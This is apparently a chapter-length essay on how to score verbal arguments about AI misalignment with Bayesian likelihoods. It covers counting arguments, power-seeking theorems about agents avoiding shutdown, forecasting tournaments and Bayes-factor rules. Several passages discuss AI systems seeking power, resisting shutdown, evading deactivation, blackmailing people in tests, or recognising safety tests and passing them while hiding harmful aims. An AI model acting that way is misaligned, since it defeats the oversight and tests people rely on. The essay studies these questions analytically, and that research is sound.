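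The author agreed that even odds would be wrong, and that some ways of encoding goals look more natural than others. His main answer was that training, not counting, determines the distribution. As an analogy, he said that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet the intelligent animals we know often have legs, because natural selection favoured legs. He thought that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that favours not killing people.

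Creationists have long made the same kind of mistake about proteins. As Gyges describes in *Counting Arguments and AI*, they count the possible arrangements of a protein's building blocks, find that only a tiny fraction work, and conclude that nature could not have found a working one by chance. The count may be right, but evolution does not pick proteins by drawing from all the possibilities at once. Natural selection does not guarantee legs or friendliness, though, so the comparison shows only that the conclusion about AI goals doesn't follow from the count, not that it is false.

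The commenter's numbers support the author's point. Purely as an illustration, he put the chance that a random network with superhuman abilities is friendly at 1 in 10^9999, rising to about 20% after training to predict human text and about 50% after further training. To get from the first number to 20%, training must favour friendly networks by a factor of about 2.5 × 10^9998. An error of 0.1% in that exponent would change the odds about ten-billionfold, turning 20% into practically 0% or 100%. Nobody could have calculated the 20% this way, so it must come from a judgement about training.

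The commenter and the author ended with fairly similar views. The commenter compared counting to noticing that a mole is growing and has blurred edges, which is a reason to have it examined but also already some evidence of cancer. The author agreed that counting gives some evidence, and that the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how people actually train the systems. Doctors have records of how often growing moles turn out to be cancerous, but nobody has such records for superintelligent systems.

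### What Turner and colleagues prove about power

Some researchers have tried to replace the loose count of goals with theorems. They start from Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as resources or staying in operation, because these would help with a wide range of final goals. If so, there is no need to separate friendly goals from harmful ones when counting, because even a harmless-sounding goal could lead an agent to seek power.

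*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent follows whichever plan earns the most reward. To define what "most" reward functions favour, the paper keeps the environment fixed, takes any reward function, and considers every way of reassigning its numbers to the states.

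Suppose a robot can either be switched off for good or keep running and settle permanently in a workshop or a garden. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the robot maximizes its average reward over an endless run. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, so the best plan avoids shutdown in the other four. With a hundred final states, the best plan would avoid shutdown in 99% of the assignments.

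The general theorem gives a weaker result than these percentages, but it applies much more widely. If one set of final states contains a copy of another, at least as many reassignments favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid it. In *Pac-Man*, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

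Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could obtain across many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states can expect 2/3, because it can choose the one with the higher reward.

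They think it may be hard for designers to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, but they also state the limits of the result. It covers only agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, conditions that trained systems rarely meet. Designers usually try to specify good rewards rather than assigning them at random. The theorems also don't establish when an agent that seeks power in this sense would take it away from people.

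### What Gallow proves about random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar starting point. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. Each complete way the world could turn out has a number for how well it would satisfy her. The numbers are independent, and no world has an advantage in advance.

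His central result is that, for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. If she has to choose once between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, the odds are even. With three or more options the odds can differ, and Gallow finds three tendencies, at least under somewhat stronger assumptions:

- She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In his example with three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
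- She is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait for one of nine later prizes, and each of the ten is equally likely to be her favourite. She will wait with a probability of 90%.
- In many simple cases, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.

He finds no general tendency for Sia to gather resources, improve her own abilities or stay alive. The tendency to keep choices open can even work against survival. In one of his examples, Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more possible futures, so if her desires are random, she will probably play.

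Gallow also stresses that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion will choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but very few will choose either. Even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, that would not make extermination probable.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute one of the tendencies that Gallow accepts. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

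### Why the results differ

Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about the waiting game and the robot, where one act leaves more final outcomes open. They disagree mostly about how much of real power-seeking resembles these cases, and the disagreement starts because they treat different things as random.

Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states, and averaging rewards over an endless run ignores everything that happens before the agent reaches its final state. Gallow applies desires to whole worlds, which include the acts that led to them, and calls this a "grand world" decision. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might dislike interrupting its calculations to take over the planet, and he thinks nobody should assume this possibility away.

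For example, an AI system might be able to make product X at once, or gather resources first and then make either X or Y. If only the product matters, gathering resources is never worse, and it is better for the half of possible goals that favour Y. If goals can also depend on the route, there are three outcomes: X at once, X after gathering and Y after gathering. If each is equally likely to be preferred, making X at once is best for a third of the goals. If gathering resources led only to X, there would be two outcomes, and making X at once would be best for half of the goals. The verbal claim that "resources are useful for most goals" is compatible with all three calculations.

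In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent moving through any finite tree of choices and chance events, with random values assigned to the final outcomes. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't assume that the agent adds up rewards over time. He finds that the claim that power is a convergent goal is true but often predicts little. For example, it may be impossible to say whether a shipping fleet or a laboratory would give an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

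| | What is random | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | The reward for each state, with the environment fixed | For most reassignments of the rewards, the best long-run plan avoids shutdown |
| Gallow | The value of each complete world, including the agent's own acts | Even odds between any two acts, with tendencies to leave less to chance, keep choices open and, in many simple cases, keep desires |
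| Tarsney | The value of each final outcome | Power is useful for most goals, but often nobody can rank options by power without knowing the goal |

All three are about what would be rational for an agent with random goals, which isn't enough to predict a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three increasingly strong claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the strongest claim.

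Thorstad's bank example works because he has other goals that forbid robbery, but whether AI systems will have such goals is what's in dispute. If their goals were drawn evenly from all possible goals, few systems would have any concern for the law. His objection and the counting argument therefore both depend on how training distributes goals.

### From aims to observations

Turning a theorem directly into a likelihood function can produce strong evidence against a hypothesis that few defenders of the misalignment claim hold. In the robot example with a hundred final states, a perfectly rational agent with random goals accepts shutdown only 1% of the time. Suppose alignment by default gives a model a 95% chance of accepting shutdown in a test. If the model accepts, the Bayes factor is 95 to 1 against random goals. But the hypothesis tested here is that today's models choose perfectly rational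 plans for randomly assigned goals, which hardly anyone believes.

Counting possible goals can suggest how to spread prior probability over the goals a system might have before any likelihood is calculated, but only when combined with an assumption about how training weights them. The marginal likelihood of the misalignment claim is then a weighted average, over those goals, of the probability that a system with each goal behaves in a given way. Those probabilities have to come from a model of how goals affect behaviour, because a count can only inform the weights.

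Suppose Ruth and Omar both accept a 99% prior probability, based on counting possible goals, that a new system has harmful aims. A system with friendly aims has a 99% chance of passing each safety test. Ruth thinks a system with harmful aims would have only a 90% chance, because its aims would sometimes show. The system then passes 100 tests in a row. The probability of this is 37% if its aims are friendly and about 0.003% if they are harmful, so Ruth's probability of harmful aims falls from 99% to 0.7%.

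Omar agrees with Ruth, except that he thinks there is an even chance that a system with harmful aims would recognise the tests and pass them as reliably as a friendly one. The same record therefore only halves his odds, from 99 to 1 down to about 49 to 1, and leaves his probability at 98%. More clean tests would barely lower it further. He could change his mind if researchers found a way to tell whether a model recognises a test, but a better count of goals would not settle his disagreement with Ruth.

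## Asking the holders of a view for their probabilities

Ruth and Omar disagree about how often a system with harmful aims would pass a safety test, and the simplest way to learn what each thinks is to ask. This approach defines an argument's meaning by the bets its holders would make. Yudkowsky and Soares could say in advance how probable they think each test result is, so nobody would need to study their sentences to choose between the broad reading and the future-only one.

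In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) similarly recommend that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets" on the questions that divide them. Scorecards would give each school a reason to honour its bets.

### From an argument to a recorded bet

The organisers first choose a question about something people will be able to observe. Tetlock and colleagues want it to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. They admit that their own questions did not always pass, for instance when they used the phrase "formally declared nuclear power".

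Each holder then gives the probability of the result if their view is true and its probability if the view is false. The ratio of the two is the holder's own Bayes factor. Many people find it easier to say how a result would change their mind, and Bayes' rule converts one answer into the other. Write V for the view and C for the result:

$$P(C \mid V) = \frac{P(V \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(V)}$$

The organisers can also check that the answers fit together, since a person's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold afterwards:

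$$P(V) = P(C)\,P(V \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(V \mid \text{not } C)$$

Finally, they record the numbers and wait. The record matters because people do not change their probabilities as much as their own numbers require. According to Collins, Philip Tetlock measured this in an earlier study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment*. When events surprised them, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, made about 59% of the required change, while "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, made 19%. If the recorded numbers called for a fall from 70% to 40%, a typical fox would stop at about 52% and a typical hedgehog at about 64%.

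### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, discussed threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's next attempt, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on what evidence should move each of them.

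The 22 participants worked through April and May 2023. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists, and the concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalists. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

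Participants read background material, argued in an online forum and met opponents on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Together with the organisers they came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. They spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of these and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers calculated the probability each person should give to catastrophe if it did not happen.

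The two groups hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI that spring.

The question expected to bring the most pairs of opponents closer was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR, which was called ARC Evals at the time, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table shows two participants' answers, under the pseudonyms the researchers gave them. The last two rows are calculated with the formula above.

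| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptical) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the finding | 31.5% | 15% |
| Probability of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Probability of catastrophe after the finding | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Probability of catastrophe without the finding | 19.4% | 0.196% |
| Probability of the finding if catastrophe is coming | 42% | 16.5% |
| Probability of the finding if it is not | 28% | 15% |

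The finding would favour catastrophe by 1.5 to 1 for Yael but only 1.1 to 1 for Blake. They now differ by 22.7 percentage points, and the researchers expect the answer to reduce this to about 21.5, a 5.35% reduction. A positive finding would push them further apart, to about 30 points. The expected convergence comes from the likelier case, in which testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

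### Why the best questions explained so little

The same question would do better for a few pairs, removing about 23% of the disagreement between one sceptic and one concerned participant. But the strongest question would typically remove 5%, and most of the 33 questions would remove much less. The researchers also compared each question with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Each person's own best question was worth 5.3% as much as the oracle for the median concerned participant and 9.5% as much for the median sceptic.

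Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might later hold, weighted by how likely each is, so someone at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The median sceptic would rise to 1%, a tenfold increase, if testers found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, adds that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

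The groups also differed more about timing than about the eventual danger. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. For the period before 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Someone who expects that to take four centuries has little reason to change their mind if 2030 is uneventful.

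Most questions from the 2022 tournament are still unresolved, but one can be scored. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, earlier than both groups expected but closer to the specialists' date. The institute leaves open how much near-term accuracy should count in favour of a group's estimate for 2100.

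### What a holder's numbers measure

We can use people's probabilities to compare their general outlooks or to work out how strongly a result favours catastrophe. Yael gives a 31.5% chance that testers will report the dangerous abilities, and Blake gives 15%. If testers do report them, the result favours Yael's general outlook over Blake's by 2.1 to 1, but by Yael's own numbers it favours catastrophe by only 1.5 to 1. The ratios differ because each forecast also depends on beliefs about how fast AI improves, how hard testers look and how strictly they apply their criteria. A bet between two people tests all of these beliefs at once, so someone with a bad argument about misalignment can win it by having a good sense of how testing organisations work.

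The participants' conditional answers also combine separate considerations. The median concerned participant would raise the probability of catastrophe to 40% if at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia officially went to war for at least a year. That increase may well be sensible, but it isn't part of any argument about what training does to an AI system's aims. Participants could also read "if this happens" as asking only about an event's effects, or also about what the event would be a sign of. A new safety law might reduce the risk, for example, but its passage might be a sign that something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most people took such signs into account, so the answers do not show whether participants thought the event itself would reduce the risk.

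Holders of one view also disagree with one another. The study asked about a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Six of the concerned participants thought this would make catastrophe less likely, and five thought it would make it more likely. On the METR question, one concerned participant added ten points because the finding would mean that powerful AI was closer. Another became a little less worried, because testers would have caught the problem in time. "The concerned view" therefore has no single likelihood. One can average the holders' numbers, as one averages over readings. If Ruth's 20% and Omar's 95% for a spotless test count equally, the average is 57.5%, and a spotless test counts against their shared sentence by 1.4 to 1, even though Omar would take the same result as slight support.

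Some people's numbers may not accurately express their own view. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people often start from a hunch about how dangerous something is and then struggle to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a constant 1% risk of nuclear war each year implies a 63% risk over a century, but people who add up the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

A holder can also protect a view by giving the result the same probability whether the view is true or false. Rules that reward accurate forecasts do not prevent this, because a person can forecast the result honestly and still deny that it bears on the view. Nine sceptics answered a question about how they would respond if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, and seven said their own estimate would not change. Those seven may be protecting their view or may not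 trust the researchers, and nobody can tell which from the numbers alone. It helps to ask about many results, including kinds of evidence that the holder has cited before. Someone who cited blackmail by AI models as support for a theory last year cannot easily say that the next blackmail test is irrelevant.

Even honest holders of a view may have little to say about the available tests. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in an adversarial collaboration about theories of consciousness. When an experiment does not directly address a theory, the theory may need auxiliary assumptions to produce any prediction, so its holders have little confidence in that prediction. Looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can also lead researchers to test claims that are peripheral to the theories.

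Participants in such projects often describe results too complicated for a scorecard. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported a change in belief, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. Some of the last group said that the work had shown when each side's intuition holds. That can be progress, but it changes what each side claims, so probabilities recorded for the old claims may no longer apply.

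### Imagining a world where the hypothesis is true

An outsider can also estimate the probabilities without consulting anyone who holds the view. Fairfield and Charman (2025) do this with political science case studies in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*. They "mentally inhabit" the world of each hypothesis, a phrase they take from an earlier writer, and ask how surprising the evidence would be there. They then estimate the likelihood ratio between rival hypotheses.

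They state the ratio in decibels, ten times its base-10 logarithm, so that weights of evidence add instead of multiplying. Three decibels (dB) is about 2 to 1, 10 dB is 10 to 1 and 20 dB is 100 to 1.

One of Fairfield and Charman's cases concerns why large oil companies have supported moderate climate policies since 2015. The accommodation hypothesis is that the companies hoped to head off harsher rules. The advantage hypothesis is that they expected to profit, because a price on carbon hurts coal more than the natural gas they sell. Vormedal and colleagues studied the case in 2020 and concluded that the companies were unlikely to be hedging against harsher rules. Fairfield and Charman began with odds of 6 dB, or 4 to 1, in favor of accommodation, because earlier research mostly supported it. They then weighed the evidence from the 2020 study.

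| Evidence | Weight | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, five European companies ask for a carbon price and mention their growing share of gas | 4 dB (2.5 to 1) | Advantage |
| In 2017 Exxon and Chevron urge President Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement | 3 dB (2 to 1) | Advantage |
| Four companies back a US carbon tax that would replace federal rules on stationary sources and, at first, shield companies from climate lawsuits | 12 dB (16 to 1) | Accommodation |
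| Companies tell investors they expect power plants to switch from coal to gas, and one links this to a higher carbon price | 7 dB (5 to 1) | Advantage |

The evidence for advantage adds up to 14 dB and the evidence for accommodation to 12 dB. The net weight is only 2 dB, about 1.6 to 1, for advantage, so the final odds still favor accommodation by 4 dB, or 2.5 to 1. Fairfield and Charman conclude that the study's evidence should hardly change anyone's mind.

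Their reasoning about the third item shows how the method works. A company that wants to avoid harsher rules would likely ask for protection from lawsuits and the removal of existing rules. A company seeking an advantage over coal might ask for these too, but they are not central to its reasons. Also, gas was already displacing coal in the United States, so a company seeking that advantage had less to gain from a tax there.

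The weights depend on how one reads the hypothesis. For the appeal to President Trump, it matters whether accommodation requires a harsher policy that politicians are already debating, or only that one might gain support years later. Fairfield and Charman assume that the later possibility is enough. For the carbon tax, they say that the weight would fall somewhat but stay moderate if the hypothesis covered only rules that governments might introduce, not those already in force. They note that two scholars might both call some evidence "moderate" when one means 8 dB and the other 18 dB. For the third item, 8 dB would leave the two hypotheses exactly even, and 18 dB would favour accommodation by 10 to 1.

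This is not yet a likelihood function in the sense used for the walnuts, since Fairfield and Charman estimate ratios only for what happened. They think no ready-made function could give a probability to every possible piece of evidence in ordinary language. They do sometimes consider what else could have happened, as in another case, where an Australian government justified its refusal to ratify the Kyoto climate treaty by pointing out that the United States had not joined. The hypothesis that domestic politics drives climate policy loses a little support here, because it spreads its probability over several other excuses the government could have chosen. But the method does not require an outsider to give a probability to every possible outcome, so it is open to Yudkowsky's objection to judging by a feeling of fit.

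### Can people inhabit the other side's world?

A LessWrong post, *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, argues that people in the AI debate often cannot do what this method requires. Imagining that a coin is biased is easy, because that world would look almost exactly like ours. Imagining that someone else's theory of advanced AI is true requires understanding it well enough to work out its consequences for questions its holders never discussed. The post suggests that this is harder than passing an "ideological Turing test", which means explaining a view so well that its supporters take you for one of them. Its author thinks that some of the people who proposed the main competing theories do not understand the others this well.

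In a survey after Rosenberg and colleagues' project, each group summarised the other's best arguments in terms close to the other group's own, yet their estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. This is compatible with the post's claim, since a good summary may not be enough to derive predictions, and the researchers allow that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer. It is also compatible with both groups understanding each other perfectly and starting from very different priors.

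The post also warns against counting the same surprise twice. Suppose training on human feedback had a 20% chance of making GPT-4 behave well under one theory and an 80% chance under a rival. The success favours the rival by 4 to 1. Later, researchers find that a cheaper method of retraining works too. Given the earlier success, the cheaper method might have had a 90% chance of working under the first theory and 95% under the rival, so the total rises only to about 4.2 to 1. Someone who treated the second success as independent evidence of the same strength would reach 16 to 1. People who keep a mental tally of papers that "felt like" evidence against a theory can easily make this mistake.

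The author compares pursuing a disagreement by looking for things to bet on with pursuing it by exploring why each side thinks as it does. Looking for bets keeps the discussion in touch with reality, but people may look only where a bet is easy to write. Exploring each side's reasons can reach the rest of the disagreement, but it can turn into navel-gazing. The author thinks Bayesian reasoning is at least as useful for exploring reasons as for finding bets.

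### Zaks's objection

Fairfield and Charman admit that their decibel values are partly subjective and arbitrary. Sherry Zaks, a political scientist, had already argued in *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2021) that the method, as it then stood, introduced more bias than it corrected. One danger is that researchers turn their own sense of how strong the evidence is into a number and end up more confident than the evidence justifies.

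Andrew Bennett, Charman and Fairfield defended the method in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2022). They argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis than under a rival. A researcher who has to imagine that the rival is true may find that a striking fact would be just as likely in that case, so it gets no weight.

This answers part of the objection, because it corrects the common mistake of stopping once the evidence fits a favoured explanation. But the researcher still has to judge the ratio, and can judge it too generously. Fairfield and Charman expect some errors to cancel, because people will overweight some items and underweight others. In the oil case, even consistent exaggeration would do little harm. If every weight were 50% larger, the totals would be 21 and 18 dB, and the net weight would rise only from 2 dB to 3 dB.

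The danger is greater when all the evidence points the same way. Suppose a researcher has ten independent observations, each worth 2 dB, but judges each to be worth 3. The total becomes 30 dB (odds of 1,000 to 1) instead of 20 dB (100 to 1). In Fairfield and Charman's analogy with sound, 3 dB is the smallest difference that an adult with good hearing can notice, so each 1 dB error would be too small to notice. If the researcher also favours one hypothesis, the errors will tend to go in the same direction and will not cancel out.

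Fairfield and Charman suggest that a panel of experts could agree on shared background information, weigh the evidence separately, and then compare their reasoning. If they still disagreed, they could report the average and the spread. For AI risk, a panel that includes holders of both views could do this before the tests and write down a probability for every possible result. Outsiders would then find it harder to fit their numbers to the results, and holders would have to explain any probability that the others found suspiciously cautious.

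## Fixed rules and ranges for translating an argument

A panel like this needs people who are willing to give numbers. Some of the arguments are nearly twenty years old, some of their proponents distrust numbers, and the numbers that proponents do give reflect their other beliefs as well as the argument. A fixed rule would avoid these problems, because anyone could apply it to the text and get the same likelihood function.

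### What a good rule should do

Statisticians have long looked for such rules, because a hypothesis such as "the drug has some effect" leaves the size of the effect open. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012), in *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection*, report that more than 30 years of proposals had produced no agreement. Most proposals began with one good idea, followed by a study of how the resulting probabilities behaved. Bayarri and colleagues instead listed what any acceptable rule must do, such as giving the same answer in metres and in feet, and checked how far these requirements determined the probabilities. The requirements largely determined them for one common problem, choosing which variables belong in a linear model.

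We can do the same for verbal arguments. A principled rule should meet four demands:

- It uses only what the argument's authors wrote.
- It ignores the data that people are about to score.
- It gives the same answer when someone relabels the outcomes or describes them in other terms.
- People on both sides could accept it before they see the result.

Verbal arguments rarely contain probabilities, so any rule for translating them must add information that isn't in the text. Rules differ in how much they add and in who chooses it. *How do I know what my theory predicts?* (Dienes, 2019) gives psychologists simple heuristics for working out how large an effect their theory predicts when they have little other information. But these heuristics are for quantities such as differences between means, and a sentence about what a mature AI will want contains no such quantity.

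The demand that relabelling not change the result is easy to meet when researchers only swap the names of two groups. *Default Bayes Factors for Testing the (In)equality of Several Population Variances* (2020) requires the Bayes factor to stay the same after such a swap. The demand is harder to meet when researchers describe the same quantity differently, for example as a speed instead of a travel time. *Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011) treats getting the same result under either description as a "necessary prerequisite" for any general rule, since the choice of description is arbitrary.

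### Four rules

**One rule is to spread probability evenly over whatever the text leaves out.** Anyone can apply this rule before the data arrive, but it fails the hard form of relabelling because the answer depends on how the missing quantity is described. The rival view gives one case of misconduct in ten audits a probability of 0.315. If a critic spreads the misalignment claim's probability evenly over misconduct rates from 0.1% to 100%, that result favours the rival view by about 3.5 to 1. If another critic describes the same quantity as the average number of audits per incident and spreads the probability evenly from 1 to 1,000, the result favours the rival view by 7.7 to 1.

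If the audits had found nothing, the critics would have disagreed even about whether that result supported the claim. Spreading probability evenly over incident rates makes a clean record count against the claim by 6.7 to 1, while spreading it evenly over audits per incident makes the same record count in favour by 1.6 to 1. Most numbers between 1 and 1,000 are large, so the second method puts most of the probability on models that almost never misbehave.

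The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a general version of this problem that the philosopher Jake Chandler based on Bertrand's paradox. Someone with no opinion about a quantity should have none about its inverse either, but no single probability distribution is uniform over both. Climate scientists face this problem with ice in clouds, because the time it stays there and the rate at which it falls describe nearly the same thing.

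Spreading probability evenly also requires a ceiling. Suppose the claim is that AI systems will cause some number of serious incidents next year. With a ceiling of 1,000, each number gets a probability of about one in a thousand. With a ceiling of a million, the claim's likelihood is a thousand times lower, even though views about AI have not changed. Bayarri and colleagues rule out arbitrarily vague distributions for this reason. They also warn that errors multiply. Being wrong by a factor of 2 hardly matters for one open quantity, but for 50 of them the combined error is a factor of 2^50, which is more than a quadrillion.

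One rule is to score a claim on its most favourable reading, the one that best fits the data. How the rate is expressed doesn't affect the result, because the best-fitting rate for one case in ten is the same whether people call it 10% or one incident per ten audits. But the rule picks the reading using the same data it then scores the claim on, so critics have no reason to accept it. It is still useful as an upper limit, because if a claim loses even on this reading, its holders can't blame the translation.

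**Averaging over readings** produces one ordinary likelihood function if both sides agree on the weights beforehand, and redescribing the results does not change it. But the weights come from outside the text, and the answer depends on how people divide up the readings. For example, listing the 50% reading of the audits as three separate readings raised the factor against the claim from 2.3 to 3.6.

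An average can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one side thinks that each of two models has a 1/3 chance of failing a test, the other side thinks 2/3, and both treat the failures as independent. Averaging the two views with equal weights gives each model a 1/2 chance of failing, but it gives a 5/18 chance that both fail, instead of the 1/4 that independence would imply. Once one model fails, the average therefore raises the other's chance of failing to 5/9, although neither side would change its estimate. This update is right for one undecided reader, because the first failure is evidence for the higher estimate, but it doesn't represent the views of two groups who have made up their minds.

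One approach is to report the range over all defensible readings of an argument. This applies what philosophers call imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief as a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each function is one member's opinion and each member updates separately on new evidence. A large enough set can treat a quantity and its inverse alike, which no single distribution can do.

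Reporting a range gives a less definite answer, and someone still has to decide which readings are defensible. If a critic adds a reading with a 90% misconduct rate to the list, the far end of the range moves from 32 to 1 against the claim to 35 million to 1 against it. But people can probably agree on a list of readings more easily than on weights, because nobody has to give up their own reading.

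| Rule | Uses only the text | Ignores the result | Survives relabelling | Both sides could accept it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | No, someone chooses what to spread over | Yes | No | Seldom |
| Most favourable reading | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| Agreed average | No, the weights are extra | Yes | Yes, unless someone splits a reading | If they agree on weights |
| Range | Mostly, but needs a limit on what is defensible | Yes, if the list comes first | Yes | Usually |

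### Counting evidence instead of weighing it

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) propose combining an even spread with a range in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, a political science paper that responds to the dispute over Fairfield and Charman's decibel weights. They share Zaks's worry about overconfidence.

In their invented example, a researcher studies why democracy broke down in a country. One theory is that elites helped an authoritarian leader into power to keep the left out of government. The rival theory is that weak institutions failed to stop him. Nine of the researcher's twelve observations favour the elite theory and three favour the rival. One of the nine is a secret memo laying out the elites' plan.

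The researcher judges each ordinary observation to be five times as probable under the theory it favours, and the memo to be 50 times as probable under the elite theory. If the observations are independent, the Bayes factor is

$$5^8 \times 50 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^3 = 156{,}250$$

A peer thinks that 1.5 is a better figure for ordinary observations and 2 for the memo. The same evidence then gives

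$$1.5^8 \times 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{1.5}\right)^3 \approx 15.2$$

If both start from even odds, the researcher's probability for the rival theory falls to about six in a million and the peer's falls to 6%. They agree on which theory each observation favors and disagree only on how strongly.

López and colleagues therefore discard the strengths and keep the count. They imagine the pool of all the observations that the researcher could have made, and write θ for the share that favours the elite theory. They take the elite theory to mean that θ is above one half, and the rival to mean that it is one half or less. If each observation is an independent draw from a large pool, the probability of a nine-to-three split is

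$$P(9 \text{ of } 12 \mid \theta) = 220\,\theta^9 (1-\theta)^3$$

This is about 0.24 if θ is 0.7 and 0.001 if θ is 0.3. Neither theory names a value, so each needs a rule for choosing one or averaging over several. The researcher would like to use 9/12 for the elite theory, which fits best, but a critic can object that this choice depends on the result. The critic might prefer a value close to 1, which would make three contrary observations almost impossible. As a compromise, they agree beforehand to average evenly over every value above one half:

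$$2\int_{0.5}^{1} 220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta \approx 0.147$$

The 2 makes the weights add up to one. The *uniform-weights* Bayes factor treats the rival the same way, averaging evenly over the values from 0 to one half, which gives 0.0071 and a ratio of 20.7. For the *worst-case* Bayes factor, the critic may choose the value that suits the rival best. That value is one half, which gives 220/4,096, or 0.054, and a ratio of 2.7.

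López and colleagues would set the rival aside only if the uniform-weights figure is at least 20 and the worst-case figure is above 1. The example passes narrowly. The range has no upper limit, because a rival that gave almost no probability to evidence for the elite theory would do arbitrarily badly.

### What the count still assumes

López and colleagues list five assumptions: that the search was unbiased, that the observations are independent, that the researcher sorted them correctly, that their weights are appropriate, and that it is reasonable to spread probability evenly over θ. They recommend checking how far each assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. In the example, a slight failure is often enough to change it.

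| Change to the example | Uniform-weights Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| None | 20.7 |
| The search finds evidence for elites 1% more easily | about 20 |
| One of the nine observations actually favours the rival | 6.5 |
| Every pair of observations has a correlation of 0.02 | 13.8 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.30 | 2.2 |
| Both theories expect a fair amount of contrary evidence | 7.4 |
| Both theories expect almost no contrary evidence | 28 |
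| Each theory expects about three quarters of the evidence to favour it | 253 |
| The memo counts as ten observations | 2,337 |

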